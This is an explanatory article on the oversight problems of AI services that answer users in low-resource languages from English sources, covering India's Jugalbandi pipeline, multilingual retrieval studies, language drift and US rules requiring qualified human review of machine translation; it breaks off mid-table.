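# Oversight when users cannot read the sources behind an AI answer

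## How a question in one language is answered from sources in another

Many AI services answer people in one language from documents written in another. For a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text or speech for training AI systems, the relevant information is often available only in other languages. Searching only in such a language is therefore marginally useful or even harmful, according to *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). In India, for example, English is the language of government and business, but only 11% of the country's 1.4 billion people speak it, according to Microsoft's *With help from next-generation AI, Indian villagers gain easier access*.

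One method is a translate-retrieve-translate pipeline. The service translates the question into the language of its documents, retrieves relevant passages, writes an answer and translates it into the user's language. The user can read the answer but cannot compare it with the source document, so it goes unchecked unless someone else does.

Governments are still building on this kind of language technology. India plans to use voice-first AI in public services (IANS, *Govt to develop multilingual AI for citizen-centric governance, public service delivery*, 2026). In October 2026, the state of Karnataka said it would use Bhashini, the national AI language platform, to offer citizen services in local languages and dialects (Webindia123, *Karnataka to leverage Bhashini AI to deliver citizen services in local languages*, 2026).

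### One spoken question and its reply

Jugalbandi, a WhatsApp assistant, worked as such a pipeline in 2023. Its builders included OpenNyAI, a group that uses AI to improve access to justice, and AI4Bharat, a language-technology centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. By May that year it covered 10 of India's 22 official languages and 171 of roughly 20,000 government programmes.

Vijayalakshmi, a cook in Bangalore who earned $100 a month and spoke no English, was among the people who tried it, The Japan Times (2023) reported. She asked aloud, in Kannada, about education scholarships. Moments later a human-like voice explained the government aid available to her 15-year-old son, according to a news story excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *India bots to the rescue* (2023).

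Six steps led from her question to that voice. Microsoft gives their order, and *Making Government Multilingual* names the speech and translation models. For a question in Kannada, the steps are as follows.

| Step | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition (IndicWav2Vec) | Voice message in Kannada | Kannada text |
| Translation into English (IndicTrans) | Kannada text | English question |
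| Retrieval | English question and a store of scheme descriptions | English text about the best-matching schemes |
| Answer writing (an OpenAI GPT model) | English question and the retrieved text | English answer |
| Translation back (IndicTrans) | English answer | Kannada answer |
| Speech synthesis (an AI4Bharat model) | Kannada answer | Voice message in Kannada |

Each step works only from the output of the step before it. If the speech recogniser writes down the wrong word, the translation model cannot check the recording, so it translates the wrong word as if Vijayalakshmi had said it. Speech recognition also depends on training recordings that many Indian languages lack. BusinessLIVE (2023) reported that villagers in Karnataka spent a few weeks in 2023 reading Kannada sentences into an app so that developers could build a tuberculosis chatbot.

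For retrieval, the builders copied scheme descriptions from a government website, myscheme.gov.in, and ran them through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program converts the user's question in the same way and looks for the closest descriptions. Prathamesh Kalamkar, a data scientist on the project, said on a podcast from the software consultancy Thoughtworks that they chose this method because villagers and government websites often use very different words for the same thing, so a keyword search would miss the match.

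A conversation usually takes more than one exchange. OpenNyAI's *Jugalbandi Chatbot* describes a program with a fixed set of states. In one it works out what the user needs, in another it asks which of several schemes the user means, and in a third it discusses a single scheme's benefits, eligibility rules and required documents. After every message, a language model chooses the reply and the next state. A user who answers two clarifying questions has therefore sent three messages through the translation model and received three translated replies, and a mistake in any of these translations can lead the conversation to the wrong scheme.

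A system can keep the intermediate texts. *Jugalbandi API*, OpenNyAI's documentation for a sister tool that answers questions about uploaded documents, lists what the tool returns after a spoken query: the question in the user's language and in English, the answer in both languages, a link to the audio, and the English source text. A developer can read all of this, whereas Vijayalakshmi heard her answer as audio.

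OpenNyAI has since marked the original schemes bot as deprecated. OpenNyAI says the bot's successor platform, Jugalbandi Manager, still comes with Bhashini's speech models. Farm advisory services such as Agri Chat have used the same chain.

### What retrieval adds, and what it leaves open

The middle of the chain is an instance of retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG: having a language model answer from passages fetched from a document collection, not from memory alone. The term comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They joined a language model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million chunks of 100 words. For a question x, the retriever gives each passage z a probability p(z | x), and the model gives each possible answer y a probability p(y | x, z) on the assumption that z is the right passage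 to use. In the simpler of their two versions, the system adds up the results over the best-matching passages:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

An answer scores well if passages that fit the question also make that answer likely. Jugalbandi's builders used a simpler method. They placed the retrieved text in the model's prompt and told the model to answer from it and to decline questions outside its subject.

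Lewis and colleagues argued for keeping knowledge in a separate store because people can inspect it and replace it when the world changes. However, people can only inspect the store if they can read the language it is written in. Retrieving a passage also does not guarantee that the answer is based on it. On one set of questions, their system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved document contained the answer, using what the model had learned in training.

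The source passage is the retrieved text that an answer is supposed to be based on. A service can leave the passage untranslated and translate only the question and the answer, as Jugalbandi did, or it can translate the passage too. Ranaldi, Haddow and Birch (2025) compared several arrangements in *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Task*. Their question-translation system translates the question into English and searches only English documents. MultiRAG searches documents in many languages and gives them to the model untranslated. CrossRAG runs the same search but translates the results into English before the model writes its answer.

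The choice of what to translate matters to anyone looking for the cause of a bad answer. If the system mistranslates the question, it searches for the wrong documents and may then report accurately on a scheme the user did not ask about. If it mistranslates a document, the model reasons correctly from altered evidence. If it mistranslates the answer, the error comes after the search and the writing have both gone well, so every English record of the exchange will look correct.

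### Answering without a translation step

In direct multilingual answering, one model reads passages in one language and writes the answer in another, without a separate translation step. The *XRAG* benchmark (2025) tests this ability with news questions that a model can answer only by combining two articles.

Translation still happens inside the model. Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, looked for it in two open models with eight billion parameters each, Aya-23 and Llama 3.1. They asked the models to translate single words across 108 language pairs and used the logit lens, an interpretability tool that converts a model's state at an intermediate layer into the word it would produce if processing stopped there. More than 90% of the correct final answers had already appeared at an earlier layer in a language other than the one requested. English was the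 most common of these languages, though it accounted for less than half of the correct intermediate words in either model. The models switched into the target language in roughly the last four layers.

An explanation of scholarship rules is much more complex than a single word, and larger models may divide the work differently. Either way, a direct system gives reviewers only an English source passage and a Kannada answer to inspect, with no English question or answer in between. A reviewer who reads both languages can see when the Kannada is wrong, but cannot easily tell whether the model misread the passage or understood it and then chose the wrong Kannada words.

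### Two checks the user cannot make

To rely on her answer with good reason, Vijayalakshmi would need to know that the source passage supports the English answer and that the Kannada translation matches it. Either condition can fail while the other holds. Suppose a passage offers a scholarship to students whose family income is below a ceiling. If the English answer omits the ceiling, the passage no longer supports it, and even a perfect translation will repeat the omission in Kannada. If the English answer includes the ceiling, the translation can still change "below" to "above". In a direct system, she would need to compare the English passage with the Kannada answer, which is no easier for her.

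A system can answer correctly even when none of the passages it retrieved support the answer. *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (Muller, Wieting and colleagues, 2023) studied CORA, a system that searches Wikipedia in many languages and answers in the language of the question. For answers that exactly matched the reference answer, raters judged whether any retrieved passage supported them. The share without support ranged from 7% in Telugu to 47% in Japanese. CORA is old and small, so these figures are not estimates for current services, but they show that users cannot infer from a correct answer that the retrieved sources support it.

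*Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (2022) points out that people use machine translation because they are not fluent in one of the two languages, but judging a translation requires fluency in both.

A link to the English page helps a bilingual relative, a village volunteer or an auditor. It restores neither check for someone who reads no English, and about a quarter of India's residents cannot read at all. A user's phone could translate the page, but she would then be comparing one machine translation with another. Muller and colleagues expected such translation to destroy the evidence for some answers, but they found no case of it when they reviewed their data by hand. That is reassuring for short factual answers like theirs, though a user would still have no way to recognise an exception. Jugalbandi's builders encountered demand for sources mainly from people equipped to use them.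 According to Kalamkar, judges wanted the original wording and a trail back to the document, while ordinary citizens wanted a paraphrase.

Showing the original text beside a translation does little to help a reader who does not know the original language. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested this on 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. Each visitor saw a Spanish message with an English translation, rated the translation and chose which of two pictures fitted the message. One message described stepping on letters and signs in many languages, and the faulty translation began "Write letters and signs". The correct picture showed a decorated floor, and the other showed a wall of sticky notes. Visitors highly proficient in Spanish noticed the errors, which did not make their choice of picture less accurate. Those with some Spanish noticed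 clumsy English but missed changes of meaning. The 63 visitors with no Spanish did not reliably notice any type of error, including awkward English that other English speakers had spotted without seeing the Spanish. The task was a low-stakes game, and a person applying for a benefit might read more carefully, but would still be unable to compare the translation with an original they cannot read.

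Readers in this position tend to judge a translation by how it sounds. In the pilot survey reported in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) found that users reacted strongly to awkward translations and were much less concerned about inaccurate ones. This is understandable, since readers can judge fluency from the translation alone, but a fluent Kannada sentence can still leave out the income ceiling. Xiao and colleagues also told visitors after each choice whether they had picked the right picture, and visitors misled by a translation became slightly less willing to use the tool again. A welfare applicant may wait weeks for comparable feedback, or never learn that the translation was at fault.

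### A faithful answer can be false

The answer a user receives is faithful if it has the same content as the source passage, including its conditions and degree of certainty. A faithful answer can still be false, because the passage itself may be wrong. Jugalbandi worked from a copy of a website that the government keeps updating. If officials raise an income ceiling and nobody refreshes the copy, the assistant can retrieve the old figure, report it with every condition intact, translate it perfectly and still tell a family that now qualifies that it does not. To find the mistake, someone has to check the passage against the current rules, because the answer and the passage would match.

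Conversely, a model may ignore an outdated passage and give the current figure from memory, making the answer true but unfaithful to the source. An auditor would still have reason to object, because they could not tell from the service's documents why this answer was right or whether the next one will be.

How much a wrong answer matters depends on the use. Vinod Sankaranarayanan of Thoughtworks thought that one about a government scheme might waste a few hours. A state law enforcement official had also asked for a version to help women and girls facing harassment, and he said a wrong answer in that setting could be a matter of life and death. ABA Journal describes a Jugalbandi-based assistant for police officers who help victims of sexual assault and cybercrime. Its developer keeps all the documents in English and gets the replies in Telugu.

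### Four views on building and supervising such services

Supporters of translating through English want separate steps because each one leaves a text that someone can inspect. Others prefer to answer directly across languages, without those steps, because every translation can lose meaning. Advocates of bilingual review say that a qualified person who can read both the source passage and the user's answer must compare them. Advocates of automatic checks would use software instead, because people cannot read every answer that a large public service sends out.

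## Translating through English or answering directly across languages

One reason to translate through English is that the vetted material in many fields is in English, so a service that answers in Bengali or Kannada has to switch languages at some point. If separate translation models turn the question into English and the answer back into the user's language, the language model only has to read and write English, which most models do better than any other language.

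*XRAG*, a 2025 benchmark of news questions, tested five models from 2024 on 1,000 questions in English and in professional translations into German, Spanish, Chinese and Arabic. Each question came with eight English articles: two that together contained the answer and six that were on the topic but did not help. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five, answered 62.4% of the questions correctly in English and 55.5% on average in the other languages. Mistral Large fell from 43.3% in English to 18.9% in Arabic. *XRAG* did not test a translate-retrieve-translate pipeline. Even with perfectly translated questions, such a pipeline could only have raised GPT-4o's average to its English score, a gain of about seven points, minus any accuracy lost in translating the answers back.

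Translating through English in separate steps also makes a system easier to repair. A team that finds its Bengali translations poor can replace the translation model without changing retrieval or answer writing. The English question and answer also stay in the log, where they can be used to trace a fault.

### An adviser for Bengali-speaking farmers

A pipeline can also be cheap. *Cost-Efficient Cross-Lingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Low-Resource Languages* (Hossain, Subhan and colleagues, 2026) describes one for farmers in Bangladesh. It answers from about 180 pages of English manuals by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the International Rice Research Institute. It uses open models and no paid services, and runs on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory.

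An open translation model first turns the Bengali question into English. A program then adds the scientific terms for words that farmers use. "Magra", for example, is a local name for the pest listed in the manuals as the stem borer, and a search for the local name alone would miss the right page. An agronomist who notices a missing word can add it to the program's list. The system then searches the manuals, which the builders cut into 650 to 700 overlapping pieces, and passes the best matches to a compressed version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. A second translation model turns the English answer into Bengali. The average question takes 15.6 seconds, which the builders consider acceptable for written advice but too slow for live conversation.

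Hossain and colleagues prompt Llama to answer only from the retrieved text and to abstain if the text does not contain the answer. To test this, they asked who the US president was, and the system rejected the question. They describe its rejection of off-topic questions as robust, but report only this one example. A harder and more likely case is a farmer asking about a disease or pesticide that the manuals leave out, because the search would then return passages that look relevant.

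The rest of the reported evaluation of answers is just as thin, with one question about the symptoms of rice blast and one about urea fertiliser, both marked as successes. Hossain and colleagues report no score for the Bengali text that a farmer would read, and they leave benchmarks and user studies to future work. They acknowledge that an error in the first translation can carry through to the search and the answer. The system is also designed for standard Bengali, although many people in Bangladesh speak regional varieties such as Sylheti, and it handles only text, which excludes farmers who cannot read. The project shows that a small team can build such a pipeline at low cost, but not whether a farmer can rely on the amount of urea it recommends.

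### Translating the documents instead of the question

The Bengali adviser translates the question and leaves the manuals in English, while CrossRAG keeps the original question and translates the retrieved passages into English.

Ranaldi, Haddow and Birch (2026), in *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Question Answering Task*, compared the two approaches on three sets of factual questions, using Wikipedia as the document collection and Google Translate as the translator. The models date from 2024. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. The table gives the results for MKQA, a question set they tested in 12 languages.

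| Model | Question translated, English search only | CrossRAG | CrossRAG's lead over the same search without translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.5% | 60.4% | 3.8 points |
| Command-R | 39.9% | 56.4% | 2.2 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.4% | 57.2% | 4.0 points |

Most of CrossRAG's 14-to-17-point lead over question translation here has little to do with translation. The question-translation system searched only English Wikipedia, whereas CrossRAG could also use articles in the other languages. The last column is a fairer test of translation because the search stays the same and only the language of the passages changes. The models scored two to four points higher when they read the passages in English. Across all three question sets, the average gain for low-resource languages was somewhat larger, at 3.7 to 5.0 points.

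*XRAG* found a similar pattern in tests that mixed English articles with articles in the question's language. Translating the question into English raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 57.6% to 58.3%. Also translating the one non-English supporting article raised it to 61.2%. GPT-4o apparently understood a foreign question almost as well as an English one, and had more trouble combining evidence in two languages.

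English seems to be a better language to translate the passages into than other languages. Ranaldi and colleagues also tried translating them into a language that resembles the question's language in some way. For Finnish questions, GPT-4o scored 60.4% with untranslated passages, 65.3% with English translations and 55.2% with Russian ones. Replacing Google Translate with GPT-4o as the translator raised CrossRAG's scores by 1.3 to 3.5 points and question translation's scores by at most 1.8. Nothing else in the system had to change, which supports the argument for replaceable steps.

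*Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems* (Park and Lee, 2025) found that translating into English made answers worse for Chinese and Korean questions. Park and Lee translated all the retrieved passages into a single language and gave them to four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. On Korean questions, Llama 3.1 scored 49.9 with Korean passages, 37.2 with the original mixture of languages and 26.5 with English passages. The score is the percentage of three-character sequences in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. A correct name in Latin letters therefore scores close to zero, while a model that reads Korean passages can copy the name in Korean script.

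This cannot be the whole explanation, because CrossRAG still does better when Ranaldi and colleagues use this measure. Park and Lee used a small open translation model, which may have produced worse English passages than Google Translate would have. Neither team tested this. Until someone does, a service for Korean speakers would be wise to run the comparison on its own documents.

In both Ranaldi and colleagues' experiments and Park and Lee's, the models wrote the final answer directly in the user's language. The results therefore don't measure what is lost when a pipeline translates a finished English answer into Korean or Bengali. They support having the model read English, but they support the full translate-retrieve-translate design only indirectly.

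CrossRAG also delays the answer. It gave the model five passages per question, and each needs translating before the model can start. A service with a small, stable collection could translate everything in advance and have someone check the result, but a service that searches the whole web could not.

### A fact-checking test in Romanian and Greek

A fact-checking experiment produced much larger gains. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) paired 190 claims in each of four languages with the fact-checking articles that examined them. A language model first removed the sentences that revealed the verdict. Two small models from 2024 then classified the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it, conflicting or insufficient. Shah repeated the test with the Romanian and Greek claims machine-translated into English.

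| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Romanian | 17.89% | 34.21% |
| Romanian, translated into English | 50.53% | 42.63% |
| Greek | 24.74% | 46.84% |
| Greek, translated into English | 64.21% | 51.05% |
| Original English | 80.00% | 58.42% |

For Llama, translation closed just over half of the gap to English in Romanian and about 70% of it in Greek. Qwen scored higher than Llama before translation in both languages and gained much less from it. Qwen also scored higher on German claims (63.68%) than on English ones.

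These percentages exaggerate how much better Llama understood the translated claims. Nearly all the Romanian claims and most of the Greek ones were false, and Shah counted an answer as correct only if it was "refuted". A model that gave this answer every time would have scored nearly perfectly. Some of Llama's gain may only mean that it answered "refuted" more readily in English.

The quality of Llama's explanations suggests this. Shah had the model DeepSeek R1 rate them on five criteria, including logic and use of evidence. After translation, Llama's accuracy on Romanian claims nearly tripled, but its explanations' total score rose only from 12.8 to 14.6 out of 25, compared with 19.0 for English claims.

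The comparison with English has weaknesses too. The English claims appear to be a different set, because the number of refuted claims differs between languages, so 80% is not the score a perfect translation would have reached. Shah reports translating the claims but does not say whether the articles were translated too. The test is good evidence that these two models handled Romanian and Greek poorly, but weaker evidence about how much a service would gain from translation.

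In another part of the experiment, Shah changed details in the sentences most relevant to a claim, and Llama's accuracy in English fell from 80% to 22% at the milder of two settings. Deleting relevant sentences at the same setting lowered it only to 56%. The larger drop is not necessarily a fault in Llama, since a model that follows its evidence should change its verdict when the evidence changes. But a mistranslation also alters the evidence, and a model that sees only the translation cannot check it against the original.

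### What direct answering avoids

Direct multilingual answering avoids some of these risks by dropping both calls to a translation model. This shortens the wait and leaves fewer components to pay for and maintain.

It also prevents a separate translator from distorting the question before the search. Ranaldi and colleagues give the example of a question about who wrote variations on "Campanita del lugar", a Spanish title for the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". Google Translate rendered the title as "Tinkerbell of the Place", and the search returned pages about Peter Pan instead of Mozart.

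A model can still mistranslate the question on its own. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, often write that working in English even when the question is in another language. In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models 250 school mathematics problems and 198 difficult science questions in several languages. The models worked through them once in English and once in the language of the question.

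The team collected the wrong answers that one model, QwQ-32B, gave when reasoning in English, and had GPT-4o-mini check them for information the model had dropped or mistranslated. GPT-4o-mini found such errors in 77% of the wrong mathematics answers for low-resource languages and 30% for high-resource ones. In science, the figures were 44% and 33%. One Hindi problem described a man who exchanges two letters a week with each of three pen pals. In its English reasoning, the model assumed he sends two letters in total and calculated that he spends two hours a week writing instead of three.

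These figures are shares of the wrong answers, not of all answers. Reasoning in English still gave more correct answers overall, and its lead grew for low-resource languages and for the harder science questions. The figures also depend on the judgments of GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human annotators in 77% of 150 cases. It checked each failed solution for a mistranslation, but finding one does not prove that it caused the failure. The tasks did not involve retrieved documents.

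The study by Saji and colleagues weakens one of the main arguments for direct answering. Leaving out the translation model does not prevent translation errors if the language model itself translates the question into English as it reasons. Designers could make the model reason in the user's language, which Saji and colleagues point out would let users follow the reasoning themselves. But their results suggest this would reduce accuracy, especially in the languages where users have the fewest alternatives.

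Better training may reduce the need for translated passages. Ranaldi and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 18,000 examples of translation into English and then gave it untranslated passages. Its accuracy on MKQA rose from 53.1% to 58.9%, slightly above CrossRAG's 57.2%, but CrossRAG kept a small lead in low-resource languages.

A stronger model may not need passages translated into English. For a Korean question about who made the song "Barbie Girl", the search returned Korean and English passages, one of which named the group Aqua. Without the extra training, Llama 3 credited Mozart and unnamed pop producers, but it answered correctly once the passages were all in English. GPT-4o named Aqua without any translation.

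### Answers in the wrong language

Direct systems sometimes answer in a language the user did not ask for. In *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (AAAI 2026), Li, Xu and Xie measured how often this happens in two small models from 2024. They translated three question sets and their supporting passages into English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian, and had people check the translations. They then kept the question, instructions and worked examples in one language and changed only the language of the passages.

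In one set of Chinese questions, the models answered in Chinese 92.0% of the time when given Chinese passages but only 68.4% of the time when given English ones, even though the prompt explicitly asked for Chinese. When given English passages, they answered 85.4% of Arabic questions in Arabic and 80.2% of Russian questions in Russian. When the models didn't answer in the requested language, they usually answered in English, even if the passages were in Arabic or Russian.

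Worked examples in the prompt, which developers often add to improve answers, made answers in the wrong language more common. In Russian, they roughly doubled the score for matching the reference answer, but the share of answers written in Russian fell from 99.1% to 89.5%.

The models had often understood the question even when they answered in the wrong language. Their answers matched the reference answers better after Li and colleagues translated them into the requested language. Many of the failures were also minor, such as a name in the wrong spelling or script.

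The team's remedy works while the model is writing. Before adding each word or word fragment, the model scores every candidate. The method multiplies the scores of candidates in the requested language by 1.1 and those in other languages by 0.9, and leaves the scores of digits and punctuation unchanged. It starts after the first few words so that the answer can begin normally. For Chinese questions with English passages, this raised the share of answers in Chinese from 68.4% to 90.6%, and the answers also matched the reference better. Completely banning words from other languages made the answers much shorter and a poorer match. However, the method requires access to the model's internal scores, which a service that pays to use a commercial model may not have.

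*XRAG* found that all five of the larger models it tested sometimes answered in the wrong language, Mistral Large most often and GPT-4o and Command-R+ least often. It counted these answers as incorrect, so some of the models' loss of accuracy outside English came from using the wrong language rather than misunderstanding the articles. In Ranaldi and colleagues' tests, CrossRAG, which uses translated passages, answered in the right language more often than the same system with untranslated passages, but it still made some of these errors.

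Answering in the wrong language is one of the easier failures to catch. A Kannada speaker who receives an English answer notices the error at once, and a simple language detector can block the answer before it is sent. Neither the reader nor the detector would catch a fluent Kannada sentence that misstates an eligibility rule.

### Which documents the model uses

If a collection contains several languages, the language of a document can affect whether it influences the answer at all. Park and Lee measured this in the search step by translating passages into a chosen language and seeing how far they rose in the ranking. Their score is the number of places the passages gained, as a percentage of the places they could have gained:

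score = 100 × Σ max(old rank − new rank, 0) / Σ (old rank − 1)

A passage that rises from 11th place to 6th gains five of ten possible places and scores 50. For English questions, passages translated into English scored 56, while those translated into other languages scored between 33 and 37. For Korean questions, passages translated into English scored 43, slightly more than the 41 for those translated into Korean. Translation was meant to preserve the content, so a passage could rise or fall because of its language alone.

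According to *All Languages Matter* (2026), current rerankers, the programs that put search results in their final order, still favour English and the language of the question. With one widely used reranker, documents in these languages made up around 60% of the candidates. The size of the effect is disputed. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) argues that structural features of a multilingual system can dominate scores of language preference, and that researchers should subtract their influence before inferring a preference.

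The model that writes the answer can also favor sources in some languages over others. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) tested this by changing only the language of one document that the model was supposed to cite. Models were less accurate at picking the right citation when that document was not in English, especially when it was in a lower-resource language such as Bengali or Swahili. An auditor who follows a citation to an English page therefore cannot assume that it was the best source the system found, because the results may have included a Bengali page with better information.

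None of this affects the Bengali farm adviser, whose manuals are all in English, but it would matter for a welfare service that holds national rules in English and state notices in Kannada. A direct system might give the Kannada notices too little weight, but a pipeline that searches only English documents would never find them. *XRAG* reports that for real questions from users in Germany, Japan and Spain, combining results in English and the user's language worked better than using either alone.

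### Accuracy or a text that someone can inspect

The measured differences in accuracy are not enough to decide between the two approaches. Most favour giving the model English passages, by a few points, but none comes from a full comparison of a translate-retrieve-translate pipeline with direct answering. The models tested were released in 2024 or 2025, even in papers published in 2026. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but we cannot be sure of this from the older results. On *XRAG*, GPT-4o lost a smaller share of its accuracy outside English than Mistral Large did, but in Ranaldi and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o gained more from translated passages on average than the two weaker models.

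Supporters of the two designs would probably disagree even if these numbers were up to date. Someone who favours translating through English can accept that a direct system makes fewer mistakes and still prefer the pipeline, because the pipeline's mistakes are easier to find. Suppose a farmer complains that the adviser recommended far too much urea. An agronomist who knows no Bengali can compare the English answer in the log with the manual. If the two agree, the fault lies in the final translation. With a direct system, the manual is in English but the answer is in Bengali, so the agronomist needs a translator before starting to investigate.

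Supporters of direct answering can object that an intermediate English text is useful only if someone reads it. Each extra translation can introduce errors into any answer, while an investigator may read the log for only one answer in ten thousand. On this view, a service that nobody audits should use whichever design is more accurate.

If a direct system also wrote an English version of each answer for the log, that record would be weaker than the pipeline's. In a pipeline, the translation model works from the English answer, so the log holds the text that was translated for the farmer. A direct model would produce the English and Bengali versions as separate outputs, so the Bengali version could give the wrong dose even if the English one gave the right dose.

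The value of the English text depends on how serious a mistake would be and whether the service has people who will look for one. An agricultural agency with a fixed set of manuals and agronomists on its staff has good reason to keep the English text. But the agronomists can check only the English, so someone else has to read the Bengali answer to find out what the farmer was told.

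## The case for review by someone who reads both languages

Professional translators, patient advocates and some regulators argue that when rights, money or health depend on a text, a qualified person who reads both languages should check it before anyone relies on it.

OTTIAQ, Quebec's professional order of translators, warned in *Translators' order cautions public about risks of using artificial intelligence for translation* (2024) that AI translations often contain errors in meaning, particularly in complex or specialised documents, and that these errors can have serious legal or financial consequences. Translators have a financial interest in compulsory review, but some people without that interest agree with them. According to The Canadian Press' *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026), Kelly Burke, Canada's official languages commissioner, considers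 AI useful for translation but thinks a qualified professional needs to be involved to avoid errors.

A bilingual reviewer can compare the source passage with the final answer and so make both checks that the user cannot. This works equally well for a pipeline and for direct multilingual answering.

### The American health rule

Some of this is already law in the United States. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation under it, 45 CFR 92.201, applies to recipients of that money, such as hospitals, clinics and insurers, as well as to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the insurance exchanges that the Act created.

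eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* allows these organisations to use machine translation, but requires a qualified human translator to review the result when the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source material contains complex, non-literal or technical language. A surgical consent form meets all three conditions and so needs review, but a notice about cafeteria hours probably doesn't.

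eCFR's *Definitions* sets out who counts as qualified. A translator must have demonstrated that they can write and understand both languages. They must be able to translate accurately and impartially "without changes, omissions, or additions", and must follow professional ethics, including confidentiality. The definition does not require a particular certificate. However, a bilingual employee's own word is not enough, as the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024) makes clear. The American Translators Association (2022) supported including these definitions when HHS proposed the rule.

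The rule also limits the use of relatives, although a bilingual relative may be the best help a patient has at home. A hospital cannot make a relative its reviewer or require patients to bring their own interpreter, and it can rely on a child to interpret only as a temporary measure in an emergency.

In the same letter, the HHS Office for Civil Rights allows some flexibility in emergencies. For example, an ambulance worker with no other way to talk to a patient may use machine translation immediately, as long as a qualified translator checks it as soon as practicable. For texts that need no review, the organisation should warn patients that the translation may contain errors. The letter explains how HHS interprets the rule but is not itself binding.

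The review duty remained in place after a federal court in Mississippi struck down other parts of the regulation in October 2025. Those parts had extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the remaining provisions are still in force, and the duty was still in the regulation's text on 20 July 2026.

### Whether the rule covers a chatbot

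The rule does not mention chatbots. According to Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services*, the framework "neither clearly encompasses nor excludes AI and machine translation".

The definition of machine translation seems to fit the last steps of a translate-retrieve-translate pipeline, since it covers automated, text-based translation that is instant and sometimes has audio input or output. If a patient asked a hospital service like Jugalbandi how much of a medicine to take, a translation model would turn the English answer into the patient's language. That text is technical, and its accuracy is essential. The rule sets no deadline for the review, but the HHS letter presents checking afterwards as an exception for emergencies, so review should normally happen before the translation is used.

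Direct multilingual answering is harder to classify because a Spanish answer may not be a translation of any finished English text. A hospital could argue that the review duty does not apply, even though its patient is just as unable to check the answer. The hospital would still have to provide meaningful access, with accurate and timely language assistance.

Even where the duty clearly applies, the translator only has to compare the Spanish answer with the English one, not to check the English answer against the source passage. A hospital that wanted both checks would also have to give the reviewer the source passage.

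The rule does not cover many people who use AI for health questions. A patient who asks a general chatbot at home is not using a hospital's service, and the company that runs the chatbot has no duty under the rule unless it receives federal health funding or is covered for another reason.

### English as the official language

In March 2025, President Trump signed an executive order making English the official language of the United States. It revoked an order from 2000 that had told federal agencies to improve access for people with limited English. In the memo *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (Department of Justice, 2025), the Attorney General announced an effort to "minimize non-essential multilingual services". She asked agencies to consider which programmes they could lawfully run only in English, and encouraged them to consider "responsible use" of AI and machine translation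 to save money.

The memo does not ask for human review. If an agency considers a multilingual service critical to its mission, the translation should be accurate and carry a note that English is the authoritative version. That note matters to someone who cannot read English, because if a translated letter gives the wrong deadline for an appeal, the deadline in the English letter still applies.

The National Health Law Program, a legal advocacy group for patients, says in *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* that the order and memo apply only to federal agencies and do not change the duties of state health departments and other recipients of federal funds. The memo does leave the Section 1557 rule unchanged. But the Department of Justice also withdrew its older guidance to these recipients and told agencies to stop relying on claims under the Civil Rights Act of 1964 against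 policies that disproportionately harm a group without any intent to discriminate. A clinic's duty to have machine translations reviewed is therefore unchanged, but the federal government has become less willing to treat poor language access as discrimination.

### Medical leaflets in eight languages

The case for compulsory review would be weaker if language models now translated medical texts as well as professionals do. In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2025: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. The models translated 22 English documents for patients, half about vaccines and half about cancer, into eight languages. They completed 702 of the 704 translations, and content filters blocked the other two.

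The main test was back-translation, in which each translation is translated back into English and compared with the original. A program called LaBSE scored how similar the two English texts were in meaning, from 0 to 1. The team treated scores above 0.90 as high and differences of 0.05 as meaningful. The models' averages ranged from 0.921 for Gemini to 0.987 for Claude. Haitian Creole (0.955) and Tagalog (0.950) scored almost the same as Spanish (0.954) and Vietnamese (0.953). Using a different model to translate back into English barely changed the results.

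Professional translations of the same documents scored 0.92 to 0.94 on this test, lower than Claude's. Claude may be better than the professionals, but the test may also reward translations that stay close to the English wording. A translator who rephrases a sentence so that patients understand it could lose points.

The team also compared the models' output directly with the professional translations, using another automatic score, COMET. All four models averaged between 0.871 and 0.876, but this score did vary by language, averaging 0.879 for high-resource languages and 0.837 for low-resource ones. The team suggests that in low-resource languages the models may express the same information differently from a human translator. But errors could equally explain the lower scores, and automatic scores cannot be used to tell the two explanations apart.

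Two further measures cover all eight languages. One is how closely the four models' translations agreed with each other, again scored by LaBSE. The other is the share of English medical terms that the models left in English.

| Language | Agreement between models | English medical terms kept |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.973 | 20% |
| Spanish | 0.951 | 21% |
| Vietnamese | 0.948 | 25% |
| Russian | 0.943 | 17% |
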